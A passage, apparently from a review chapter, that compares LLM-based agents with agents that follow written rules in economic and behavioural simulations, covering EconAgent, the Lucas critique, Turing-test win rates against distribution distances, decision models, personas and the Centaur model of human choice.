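The formula is also much cheaper. One EconAgent simulation cost about $30 and took two hours, whereas an ordinary computer can calculate 24,000 power functions almost instantly. Li and colleagues tuned their rule-based households by trying four values for each of three settings. Trying all 64 combinations with the LLM households would have cost about $1,900. Researchers can reduce this cost by training a small model to imitate the large one's answers, as Guan, He and colleagues (2025) did in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*. But the small model's rule is no easier to read than the large one's.

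An agent that follows a written formula will also give the same answer in ten years. EconAgent used the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, so nobody can rerun the original simulation. Running the same prompts on a newer model would test different agents.

The main argument against fixed rules is the Lucas critique. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that a rule estimated from past behaviour can fail when policy changes, because the behaviour was partly a response to the old policy. His best-known example was the Phillips curve, the tendency of wages to rise faster when unemployment is low. A government that sees this pattern may try to reduce unemployment by allowing more inflation. But once people expect the extra inflation, they ask for higher wages, and the pattern no longer holds.

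Lengnick's household shows this weakness if the government announces a tax increase for next year. The household keeps spending as before until the tax reduces its income, because its formula doesn't include announcements. The researcher can add them, but then has to decide how strongly households will react, which may be what the simulation is supposed to show. Some rule-based agents switch between rules as conditions change, as in many models of price forecasting, but someone still has to write the rule for switching.

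An LLM household can respond to an announcement in its prompt, which is a real advantage over one that follows a formula. Li and colleagues tested this by adding one sentence to the prompts from March 2020 onwards, saying that the US government had declared a national emergency over COVID-19. Unemployment in the simulation jumped, as it did in reality, though not by the same amount. This is weak evidence that the model can predict reactions to something new, because GPT-3.5's training text ran into 2021 and included plenty of reports that unemployment had soared. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their agents still need more realistic responses to subtle policy changes.

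Tax policy has a similar problem. *LLM Economist* (2025), a simulation whose agents have personas based on US census statistics, notes that a standard formula for optimal tax rates assumes a fixed elasticity of taxable income. This elasticity measures how much people's reported income changes when they get to keep more or less of it. The simulated citizens periodically vote on who sets the taxes, and the paper says this mitigates the Lucas critique because the rules can evolve with the economy. However, Lucas was concerned with how people's decisions change after a new policy. Voting lets the policy adapt, but it doesn't show that the simulated taxpayers react to a tax as real ones would.

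### What EconAgent reproduced

Li and colleagues compared their LLM households with four alternatives. In one, households followed Lengnick's written rule. In another, they followed a written rule from a 2011 model called CATS, and in a third, each household was given one of those two rules at random. In the fourth, a neural network learned by trial and error to maximise a household's utility.

With the LLM households, annual inflation stayed between −5% and 5% after the third year, while in the other economies it sometimes exceeded 20%. Unemployment mostly ranged from 2% to 12%, compared with about 46% for the neural network. Li and colleagues also report that only the LLM households reproduced both the Phillips curve and Okun's law, the tendency of output to fall when unemployment rises. For the Phillips curve, the correlation between unemployment and wage growth was −0.619, and for Okun's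 law the correlation was −0.918. Five repeat runs gave similar results.

These results are less impressive than they look. Okun's law follows almost directly from how the simulation defines output. Every worker produces 168 units a month, and real output is the number of units multiplied by a fixed price. If unemployment rises from 4% to 8%, output has to fall by 4/96, or 4.2%, even if households decide at random whether to work.

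The unemployment rate is also easy to match. The simulation has no firms, so nobody loses a job, and a household is unemployed when it doesn't choose to work. A rate of 2–12% means that GPT-3.5's answers about willingness to work averaged between 0.88 and 0.98. The prompt encourages such answers. After an agent goes a month without work, the prompt includes the phrase "became unemployed", which the researchers chose partly to make the agent more inclined to accept the next offer.

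The Phillips curve is a better test because the written rules reversed it. The example household shows why this might happen if 10 of 100 such households stop working. Production falls by 10%, but each of the ten still spends $1,970 from its savings, so total demand falls by only about 5%. Goods run short, and wages rise while unemployment is high. For wages to fall, the 90 households that still work would also have to cut their spending by about 5%. The CATS rule has a similar flaw because it keeps savings in proportion to income. Taken literally, it would make a household with no income spend everything it has.

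The LLM households' average spending share was significantly lower in the year with the highest unemployment than in the year with the lowest. When Li and colleagues asked one agent why, it cited "continued deflation in the labor market". That explanation partly repeats the researchers' prompt, where a fall in an agent's wage is described as "due to the deflation of the labor market". The agents evidently used this information sensibly, but the researchers had already interpreted the economy for them.

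The comparison also put the written rules at a disadvantage. The rules for working in Lengnick's model and CATS depend on firms, which Li and colleagues' simulation did not include, so they wrote a new rule. The original models might have done better in the economies they were designed for.

A successor to EconAgent shows how little these aggregates reveal about individual households. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *EconAI*, added firms, a longer memory and an index of each agent's economic sentiment. The language model supplies a new sentiment reading each quarter, and the program combines it with the old index:

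*new index = λ × old index + (1 − λ) × latest reading*.

The researchers set *λ* between 0.8 and 0.95. At 0.9, one pessimistic quarter counts for only a tenth of the new index. When an agent's confidence is low, another formula uses the index to adjust its decisions, so that pessimism reduces spending and increases willingness to work. Written rules therefore determine part of these LLM agents' behaviour.

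In EconAgent, the agent that complained about deflation had become slightly less willing to work. Agents in the two designs thus react to bad times in opposite ways, yet the evidence for both designs is that they produce realistic inflation and unemployment. Deciding which reaction is more human would require data on individual people.

### When the totals match but the individuals don't

A simulation can match past total spending and still wrongly forecast the effect of a policy that treats some people differently from others. Suppose two simulations each have 100 equally wealthy households. In the first, every household spends half its money. In the second, 50 households spend 30% and the other 50 spend 70%. Total spending is identical, so a researcher who looks only at totals can't tell which simulation is more realistic. If the government gives $1,000 to each household that spends 70%,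 total spending rises by $35,000. The same payment to any 50 households in the first simulation raises total spending by only $25,000.

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared LLM agents with people in a network where participants repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with their neighbours. The agents reproduced the overall course of cooperation but not the spread of individual behaviour. The researchers also estimated how each group's willingness to cooperate depended on how many neighbours cooperated. Both groups responded to their neighbours, but the agents followed different rules rather than a noisy version of the human rule, and in some cases the rules differed in kind, not just in degree.

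Agents that follow written rules can match the totals of LLM agents in the same superficial way. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of agent in a sustainability game. Twenty agents on a network build industry and armies, attack neighbours to take their industry, and use up a shared biosphere. If the biosphere runs out, everyone loses. The LLM agents, which ran on GPT-5 mini, could weigh anything in their prompt, while each rule-based agent had fixed numerical preferences for what to build and whom to attack.

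Each agent starts with 5 units of polluting industry, 10 of clean industry and 5 of military force. Every turn, the biosphere shrinks by one unit for each unit of polluting industry, and by one for each unit of military force beyond the agent's clean industry. At the start, the 20 agents use 100 units a turn. If nothing changed, a biosphere of 4,000 would run out at the end of the 40-turn game.

The researchers gave all the rule-based agents in a run the same randomly drawn preferences. For each LLM experiment, they picked the 1% of rule-based runs that most closely matched its attack rate and resource levels over time. These runs had fairly similar levels of aggression, opportunism and risk aversion, so simple rules could approximate the overall behaviour of the LLM agents. But picking the closest 1% of many runs with random preferences makes a reasonable match likely.

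The rules did not reproduce the effects of changing the prompt. Allowing the LLM agents to announce their next attack cut the share of runs in which the biosphere ran out from 40% to 7%, even though the number of attacks rose slightly. When the agents could also see how truthful their neighbours had been, the biosphere never ran out. The rule-based agents could not react to announcements or reputation because none of their preferences depend on either.

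The LLM agents' reactions weren't always helpful. When the prompt told them how much of a large biosphere was left, they preserved 57% of it, compared with 73% without this information, presumably because they could see that it was in no danger. Bhandary and colleagues state the opposite in their abstract, that this information reduced depletion. The game shows that LLM agents are more responsive than agents that follow these rules, but it had no human players, so it doesn't show that LLM agents respond as people would.

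### Checking agents against a known rule

When an LLM agent reacts to a change in its prompt, the researcher needs to know whether it is reacting to the meaning or to something trivial. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Ju, Williams and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 agents to do what the Hegselmann-Krause model of public opinion does with a formula. In that model, each person adopts the average opinion of their contacts but ignores anyone whose view is too far from their own. If opinions run from −1 to 1 and the limit is a difference of 0.9, a person at 0.2 with contacts at 0.5, 0.8 and −0.9 ignores the last one and moves to 0.65.

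The LLM version used opinions about free markets and planned economies. It turned each number into a statement, such as "slightly in favor of" the free market, and the agent wrote a post expressing that view. The program then selected the contacts within the limit, and the agent read their posts and wrote an updated opinion. The model converted this text back into a number from −5 to 5. The researchers restarted from the formula's numbers each round, so errors could not build up.

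The table shows how often LLaMA-2 ended up on a different side of the debate from the formula, or was wrongly neutral. The second column differs only by a slight rewording of the question used to convert text back into a number. The third column's version of that question was for getting the score in one step, instead of the side first and then the strength.

| Chance that two agents are in contact | Original prompts | Reworded question | One-step score |
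|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15.7% | 26.3% | 58.0% |
| 50% | 15.5% | 18.4% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 9.2% | 23.2% | 48.4% |
| 100% | 11.8% | 44.0% | 49.3% |

Even the formatting of the prompts affected LLaMA-3's accuracy. When Ju and colleagues removed the line breaks and apostrophes, its average error fell from 2.1 to 1.2 points. Detecting this improvement required the formula as a point of comparison.

Both changes in the table affected only the last step, where the model reads an opinion it has already written. They show that the measurement was fragile, but are weaker evidence of how the agents formed their opinions. This distinction matters little in practice in an ordinary simulation, because the misread number would go into the next round.

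These models are now old, and some of their successors are much steadier. In the gambling tests by Mikaelson and colleagues, rewording had no effect on GPT-5.6 but still affected Claude Opus 5. Researchers therefore have to repeat such checks for each new model. A written rule does not need this check, though it can still describe people poorly.

### Letting the model write the rules

One way to combine the two approaches is to have a language model write the rules before the simulation starts. *Beyond Black-Box Agents* (Tang and Törnberg, 2026) describes a system in which the researcher specifies the problem and the model proposes variables and decision rules. The researcher can inspect, change or reject these rules before the model turns them into code and suggests tests. The simulation then runs without a language model, so it takes little compute and is repeatable.

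They first tried it on Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, in which residents move when too many of their neighbours belong to another group. The language model proposed this rule:

*signal = α × share of neighbours from own group + (1 − α) × share of neighbouring sites that are vacant*.

A resident moves if the signal is below its preference for living among its own group. In a simulation with 300 residents on a 400-cell grid, the two groups separated into clusters, much as in Schelling's model.

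Including vacant sites in the generated rule can reverse a resident's decision, although Tang and Törnberg say that it makes an assumption explicit without altering the core mechanism. Suppose *α* and the threshold are both 0.5, and a resident has eight neighbours, five of them from its own group, and no vacant sites next to it. Its signal is 0.5 × 0.625, or about 0.31, which is below the threshold, so it moves even though its own group is the majority. Under Schelling's rule with a tolerance of 50%, it would stay, because only three of its eight neighbours are from the other group.

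A researcher could find this problem with one line of arithmetic and correct it before running anything, but might not notice the same preference inside an LLM agent. Tang and Törnberg call their results preliminary. They point out that the language model's training data probably included descriptions of Schelling's model, so reproducing it is a weak test of whether the system can find good rules for less familiar problems.

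The rules also lose the flexibility that made LLM agents attractive. Once fixed, they can't respond to an announcement nobody anticipated, so the Lucas critique applies to them as it does to Lengnick's formula.

### Which predicts people better?

Few experiments directly compare how well LLM agents and agents that follow written rules predict individual people. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) comes close. It had language models either predict a player's next moves directly or write programs that would behave like the player. With DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a small model trained for programming, the score rose from 0.310 for direct prediction to 0.522 with the best version of the programs. With DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a general model of the same size, the same version barely changed the score, from 0.266 to 0.271. The players in these tests were following scripts, which favours writing programs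 to predict them, and people may be harder to capture in a program.

In the demand-forecasting task from *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, a simple rule reproduces human behavior better than language models do. The models reacted less than people to the latest forecast error, while a rule that corrects 59% of each error, the human average when demand was stable, matches that average by construction. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the rule is based on the human data and the language models needed no fitting. The rule also fails in the way Lucas described, because its correction stays at 59% even though people reacted more strongly when the level of demand kept shifting.

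A rule with no fitted parameters can predict choices reasonably well. In Horowitz and Plonsky's tasks, choosing the option that paid the most in the previous round matched 67% of people's choices. An LLM agent meant to predict individuals' choices in those tasks should therefore at least beat 67%.

*Aligning LLM agents with human learning and adjustment behavior* (2025) predicted the repeated choices of individual travellers. An LLM agent with only a memory of a traveller's past choices was right 54.9% of the time. Accuracy rose to 65.5% when the agent was also given a persona, a written description of the traveller that a second agent learned from those choices. The persona helped most clearly with travellers who changed their strategy substantially over time, whose choices a fixed rule should have the most trouble predicting. Two agents built on theories of behaviour, one called "Bounded-LLM",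 did worse than the agent with only a memory.

The improvement is encouraging, but the test covered only 15 people. The person-by-person results compare the new method with three other LLM agents but not with any written rule. If a traveller usually takes the same route, a one-line rule that predicts they will take it again will usually be right, so it is unclear how close such a rule would have come to the 65.5%.

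## When can LLM agents stand in for people?

Researchers call a model that replaces human participants a human surrogate. A surrogate can think differently from people, but it has to match them in whatever the research depends on, which may be the typical choice, the variety of choices or how choices change over time. A model can match people in one of these and not in the others.

### A Turing test for choices

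In Alan Turing's imitation game, an interrogator tries to work out which of two partners is a machine. Mei, Xie and colleagues adapted this idea to economic games in *A Turing Test* (2023), which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2024. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each played every role in six games 30 times. The study compared their choices with those of 88,595 people, mostly students, who had played the same games.

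Each comparison draws one choice from the model and one from a person, and the choice that is more common among people wins. GPT-4 won 45.2% of comparisons on average, while people matched with each other won 39.5%. By this standard, GPT-4 passed and GPT-3.5 failed, winning only 30.0%.

A model can seem more human than people because of how the test keeps score. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, write the win rate as

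*W = Σₖ Σₗ qₖ pₗ · 1{pₖ > pₗ}*,

where *pₖ* is the share of people who choose option *k*, *qₖ* is the share of the model's answers on that option, and the last term is 1 if option *k* is more common among people than option *l* and 0 otherwise.

Suppose people choose among three options with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and in each comparison the more popular option wins. A model that always picks the first option beats a person half the time and ties the other half. A person compared with another person wins 0.31 of the time, by picking the first option against either of the others (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25) or the second against the third (0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06). The model wins more often because its choices never vary.

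When GPT-4 proposed a split in the ultimatum game, where the other player can reject the offer and leave both with nothing, it offered half the money all 30 times. It won 66.1% of its comparisons with people and tied the rest, while people won 39.6% of their comparisons with each other.

Mei and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a model can't lose their Turing test if it always plays the most common human choice. They add that an interrogator who knew how the model behaves would catch it. In their example, the model picks the first option twice as often as people do, so a player who picks that option is twice as likely to be the model as a person.

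A model doesn't score better for lacking variety when researchers measure the distance between whole distributions. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the three options are steps on a scale and the model always picks the first, 0.3 of its answers have to move one step and 0.2 have to move two steps to match people's answers, a distance of 0.7. Where the options have no order, researchers can use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, *Σ pₖ log₂(pₖ/qₖ)*, which heavily penalises a model that never gives an answer that people do give. To keep the divergence finite, Saxena and colleagues mix 1% of random choice into every distribution.

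| Model | Wins | Losses | Wasserstein distance | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same shares as people | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| Always the first option | 0.50 | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Each option equally often | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last row shows the opposite weakness, because a model that picks at random is fairly close to people by both distances even though it uses no information about them. A model's distance therefore needs to be compared with that of random choice, especially when human answers vary widely.

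*How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied both kinds of measure to 17 older models. Llama 3.1 405B won 46.4% of comparisons and Gemini 1.5 Pro 29.9%, but their Wasserstein distances from people were almost identical, at 22.3 and 22.2. Llama's distance from another model, Mistral Large 2, was only 4.5. The model closest to people was a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, probably because its answers varied more.

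A model whose answers vary little may still resemble a person. Mei and colleagues point out that the human spread comes from thousands of individuals, while GPT-4's 30 answers come from one model, and a single person might vary just as little. But a model with such a narrow spread can't represent a population, and the University of Michigan's account of their study lists product design, policymaking and education as areas where this is a limitation.

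### Decision models

LLMs write their answers, so a researcher has to ask the same question many times to learn how often an LLM chooses each option. Decision models, a new type of AI model, take a description, a question and a list of options, and return a probability for every option at once. Saxena and colleagues compared 10 decision models with 8 LLMs in November 2026, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

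The experiments covered three kinds of decision. The first came from a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey that asked households what they would do if their income rose or fell by 10%, with seven possible answers such as "Spend some and save some". The second came from five of the games that Mei and colleagues had used, with seven roles in total. The third came from an experiment that the economists Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais had run with real applicants to a call centre, who chose between a standard office job and one with a different arrangement, such as working from home, at various wages.

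The table covers the four models that score highest on a general benchmark of decision models. Each comparison pairs one of them with one LLM, and some LLMs ran with more than one reasoning setting.

| Experiment | Closer to the spread of human answers | Higher win rate in the Turing test |
|---|---|---|
| Spending survey | Decision model in 36 of 36 | Decision model in 6, LLM in 7, no clear difference in 23 |
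| Economic games | Decision model in 79 of 80, no clear difference in 1 | LLM in 80 of 80 |
| Choice of job | Decision model in 36 of 36 | Not tested |

In the spending survey, GPT-6 Sol had a higher win rate than all four decision models, but its KL divergence from people was about 1.9 bits, compared with 0.66 for random choice and 0.24 to 0.43 for the decision models. By this measure, anyone estimating how many households would cut their spending would have done better to assume that all seven answers were equally common than to use GPT-6 Sol.

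The 79 out of 80 result for the games is less impressive than it looks. Saxena and colleagues tried each of the four decision models with two answer formats. Five of the eight combinations were closer to people's answers than random choice was, by at most 2.4% of the range of possible answers, and the other three were further away. The decision models beat the LLMs mainly because the LLMs concentrated on a few answers and people didn't. The decision models did reflect human behavior to some extent, since their win rates were 4 to 9 points higher than random choice would achieve.

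The job experiment is better evidence for decision models because it tests how they respond to a change. As the wage gap between the two jobs grew, the share of applicants who chose the better-paid one rose gradually, and so did the decision models' probabilities of choosing it. The LLMs mostly switched from one job to the other at a particular wage. But Mas and Pallais had estimated that 25–30% of applicants were inattentive and chose at random. Saxena and colleagues removed this inattention from the human data before the comparison. Almost none of the models showed anything like it, so a simulation of real applicants would have to add it back.

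Decision models are also cheap. Saxena and colleagues estimate that a simulation in which 10,000 agents each make 50 decisions would cost about $3 and take 4.5 hours with Perplexity's decision model, compared with $436 and 24 hours with GPT-6 Sol.

These are mostly single decisions, though, and a model that gets the spread of choices right once may still get repeated decisions wrong. Suppose half of all households save every month and the other half never do. A model that gives saving a probability of 50% matches this population in any one month. But if the simulation draws a new choice for each household every month, only one household in 4,096 will save for 12 months in a row, instead of half. The simulated households would end the year with much more similar savings than the real ones. To avoid this, researchers need to give each agent a stable character or a history, and then test whether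 the model uses it as people would.

### Do LLMs lack the human part of a decision?

Po Han Teo, an independent researcher, argues that better models won't make LLMs play games as people do. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, builds the argument in steps:

1. Human play equals the classical solution of a game plus a correction: *y(human) = y(classical) + δ*.
2. The correction *δ* comes from people's limited ability to compute, and it follows patterns, so it isn't just noise.
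3. The solutions of well-known games appear in textbooks, papers and exam answers, and therefore in the text that LLMs learn from.
4. An LLM retrieves the solution without working under human limits, so it produces *y(classical)* and no correction.
5. LLMs can therefore replace people only in situations where the human correction is small.

In the ultimatum game, the classical solution is for the responder to accept any positive offer, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the money.

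Teo anticipates two objections. The first is that an LLM can act loss-averse or fair-minded if the prompt asks for it. Teo considers this retrieval too, of examples of human behaviour. The second is that reasoning models do calculate. Teo accepts this but argues that they are limited by available compute and context length, whereas people are limited by working memory, emotion and time pressure, so any correction the models produce should follow different patterns from people's.

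The first premise is true by definition, as Teo accepts, because *δ* is whatever remains after subtracting the classical solution. The second is more doubtful. Someone who rejects $10 out of $100 can tell that $10 is more than nothing. They may care about fairness or want to punish the other player, and more computing ability wouldn't change that. Simon's homeowner raises a different problem. He never calculates the optimal price, so describing his choice as the optimum plus a correction explains little about how he made it.

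The fourth premise conflicts with the evidence. In the dictator game, one player decides how much money to give to another, and the classical solution for a selfish player is to give nothing. Many people do that, but Mei and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 never did. Teo's own survey reports that GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-off prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people, although almost every textbook on game theory explains why defecting pays more. If the models retrieved anything in these games, it was a norm of fairness or cooperation, not the classical solution.

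LLMs also make errors and produce bubbles of their own. GPT-4o set a reserve price of about 2 with a single bidder, far below the textbook optimum. OpenAI's o3 recognised the forecasting experiment and still produced a bubble every time. The strict claim that LLMs have no correction is therefore false for several models, even in famous settings.

The evidence better supports a weaker version of the argument. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini forecast the fundamental value when they played among themselves, and many newer models choose between simple gambles by calculating each one's average payoff. When models make errors, those errors often follow a different pattern from people's. For example, Qwen3-14B's bubbles rose too fast and fell too slowly.

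Teo proposes four tests to tell human corrections from those of LLMs. They check whether the correction depends on features of the game, leans in one direction, depends on the player's earlier choices, and survives rewording. The last two don't reliably distinguish people from LLMs. Teo expects LLM play not to depend on the model's earlier choices, but in bandit tasks LLMs often stuck with an option after an early win. Stability under rewording isn't unique to people either, since GPT-5.6 Sol's choices between gambles did not change at all when the wording changed.

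Teo predicts that people will depart further from the classical solution when they face a named opponent than when they see only the average behaviour of a group, by at least half a standard deviation. This has not yet been properly tested. If it is right, LLMs would be safer substitutes for people in large anonymous markets than in two-person bargaining.

### Personas and individual traits

The simplest way to add variety is to give each agent a persona, but demographic details evidently weren't enough to make the models answer like people in the spending survey. Saxena and colleagues gave every model the age, sex, race, state, education, marital status, employment and income of 1,000 real respondents, and most of the LLMs still matched people less well than random choice did.

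Part of the problem is that persona descriptions contain little information about behaviour. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which persona details accounted for less than 10% of the variance in people's annotations of text. Because this figure describes the human answers, even a model that used the persona perfectly would have had little information to work with. The paper instead treats the figure as a sign that models play their roles weakly.

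Measured behaviour should be more informative. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino, 2025) used a survey that had paid 1,000 Americans to make choices revealing 21 traits, including patience, trust, risk aversion and dislike of having less than others. Each LLM agent received one person's scores and played the ultimatum game with 100 coins. The temperature was zero, so differences in the agents' choices had to come from their personas and, for agents responding to an offer, from the offers.

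The table shows the Wasserstein distance from human players in another experiment, multiplied by 100. The second version of each persona used only six of the traits.

| Model and role | No persona | 6 traits | 21 traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, responder | 0.289 | 0.137 | 0.090 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, responder | 0.332 | 0.213 | 0.141 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, responder | 0.227 | 0.082 | 0.172 |
| GPT-4o, proposer | 1.13 | 0.961 | 0.923 |
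| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, proposer | 1.25 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, proposer | 1.49 | 1.00 | 1.15 |

Without personas, the responders accepted nearly every offer above 20 coins. Adding personas made them reject low offers more often, as people do. The proposers improved less, perhaps because a proposer has to predict how someone else will react, and a list of its own traits doesn't help much with that.

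The improvement for responders is real but not very surprising, because telling an agent that it strongly dislikes having less than others almost tells it to reject an unfair offer. The traits and the game results also came from different groups of people, as Kitadai and colleagues acknowledge, so the experiment can't show whether an agent with someone's traits makes that person's choices. Gemini did better with six traits than with 21, so a researcher has to choose how many to include. Making that choice using the same human data that the agents are supposed to predict would exaggerate the fit.

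### Training on human choices

A more thorough remedy is to train the model on people's choices. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. For each experiment, the researchers kept 10% of participants out of the training data and tested how well Centaur predicted those participants' choices.

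Each model's score is its negative log-likelihood, the average of *−ln P*, where *P* is the probability the model gave to the choice the person actually made. Centaur scored 0.44 (a typical probability of about 64%), the untrained Llama 0.58 (about 56%), and the best specialised psychological models 0.56 (about 57%). Centaur also predicted choices better than Llama in several experiments that were not in its training data, including one with a new story and one with an extra option.

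Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on four tasks after removing the instructions or replacing them with an order to always answer "J". Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did, and it didn't follow the order. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on statistical cues and doesn't understand instructions.

The order to answer "J" is weak evidence for this, because Centaur is built to predict a person's choices. If the record shows the person pressing other keys, predicting "J" every time would be a mistake. Centaur also predicted best with the original instructions, so it did use them. The tests without instructions are more troubling, because Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks when Liu and Ding left only the sequence of past choices.

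Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested the shortcut explanation more widely with 14 smaller models they trained on the same data. Hiding the content of the options and feedback removed 75.7% of what the models had learned, and their performance fell below chance. Past choices alone therefore can't explain the models' success.

Their other main finding limits where researchers can rely on such models. For new participants in familiar experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur, which has 70 billion. In 18 unfamiliar experiments, the models did much worse and differed more from one another. Only three of the 14 beat an untrained Qwen3-14B. Most of the others were smaller than that model, so this doesn't prove that training hurt them. But their good results on familiar experiments did not carry over.

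For repeated decisions, the most serious criticism comes from *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025), which separates predicting a person's next choice from generating a whole series of choices. Suppose a player chooses option A for 55 rounds, notices that B has become better, and chooses B for the next 45. The rule "they will repeat their last choice" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but only because it uses the player's actual previous choice each round. If it used its own previous output instead, starting with A, it would produce A in every round.

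Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on a task with two options whose chances of reward, 80% and 20%, swapped after 50 rounds. Centaur predicted choices better than Llama did, but when it played alone it adapted to the swap less well, and in some runs it never switched. The choices to be predicted came from a simple learning formula, not people, so the comparison with human behaviour is indirect. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where players must discover a sorting rule that changes without warning, Centaur made considerably more errors than people.

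The evidence conflicts on a third task, in which people explore more with six choices left than with one. When Binz and colleagues let Centaur play it alone, it earned about as much as people (54.1 points compared with 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur didn't reproduce the effect of having more choices left or people's improvement over the rounds. The two groups looked at different statistics, so both can be right, but similar earnings are the weaker evidence.

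In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without modelling cognition. This matters to psychologists who want an explanation, but a surrogate can be useful without one. For a researcher who wants to simulate 50 rounds of a market, it matters more whether Centaur's series of choices looks human when nobody corrects it.

### What different uses demand

Piloting an experiment is the least demanding use of LLM agents. A pilot can reveal confusing instructions or payoffs that make every choice equally good, and a false lead wastes only a follow-up study with people. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used Centaur this way. AI agents designed 50 experiments, ran each on 25 simulated participants and developed theories from the results. The researchers then tested these theories on ten experiments with people. The theories predicted one probability for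 each pair of options, regardless of what came before, so their success is weak evidence about tasks that involve learning.

For a pilot, trying several models and a few reworded prompts, then a small group of people, is usually enough. But researchers shouldn't use the agents to decide how many people to recruit. The number needed to detect a given difference grows with the square of the standard deviation. In the auctions described earlier, the standard deviation of reserve prices was two to three times as large for people as for LLMs, so a researcher who relied on the LLMs would recruit between a tenth and a quarter of the people needed.

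Predicting an average effect is harder, because the model has to get the size of the difference between two conditions right. It is still easier than predicting the outcome in either condition. If a model overstates cooperation by 20 percentage points in both, the errors cancel out and the difference is still correct. The difference will be wrong if the model reacts too strongly to the change between conditions, as GPT-4 did when a business story became a story about friends. According to Saxena and colleagues, a 2026 study by Ashwini Ashokkumar and three co-authors found that LLMs can predict treatment effects accurately even for experiments published after their training.

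Experiments whose results the model hasn't seen make the best test, since it can't recall the answers. The researcher should fix the prompts before seeing the human data, then compare the model's predictions with a simple rule, such as predicting that the effect will equal the average of earlier, similar experiments. Saxena and colleagues changed the wording of one survey question, told the models to act like a human and removed the LLMs' standard opening instruction. None of these changes altered their main survey result. But they note that all the human data were public before the models were trained, so memory may have helped.

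LLM agents can simulate a population over time only if their choices are spread like people's in each round, their individual habits persist as much as people's do, and they react to earlier results as people would. The agents have to play without human choices to correct them, and the researcher should compare their whole sequences of choices with those of people whose data were not used to choose the prompt or train the model. Comparing one half of the human participants with the other half shows how close a match is realistic. Agents can also seem less human as an interaction gets longer. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4's rating for human-likeness fell from 51% after three turns to 13.3% after 20.

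Simple rules are a hard baseline to beat here, as copying the last winner was in Horowitz and Plonsky's tasks. Repeated runs are just as important. Qwen3-32B produced a bubble in 6 of 15 markets. At that rate, a researcher who ran three markets would see no bubble about 22% of the time and might conclude that the model never produces one.

Policy questions are also difficult because nobody has observed the answer yet. Wang and colleagues point out that checking a policy's predicted effects on a large scale is extremely expensive. The closest substitute is to test the model on a past policy whose results are unlikely to be in its training data, with separate figures for rich and poor households or for other groups that the policy affects differently. Separate figures are needed because a correct total can hide the wrong response to a targeted payment, as the household example in the previous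 section showed.

Corrections don't transfer reliably between models either. According to Wang and colleagues, LLMs typically show a stronger preference for immediate rewards than people do, but GPT-5.2's financial advice implied valuing the future more than the present. Adjusting every model for impatience would have made GPT-5.2's error larger.

A policy simulation should therefore run with several models, several wordings and at least one set of written rules, and report the full range of results. If the ranking of two tax plans depends on the model or the wording, the simulation gives no reason to prefer either plan.
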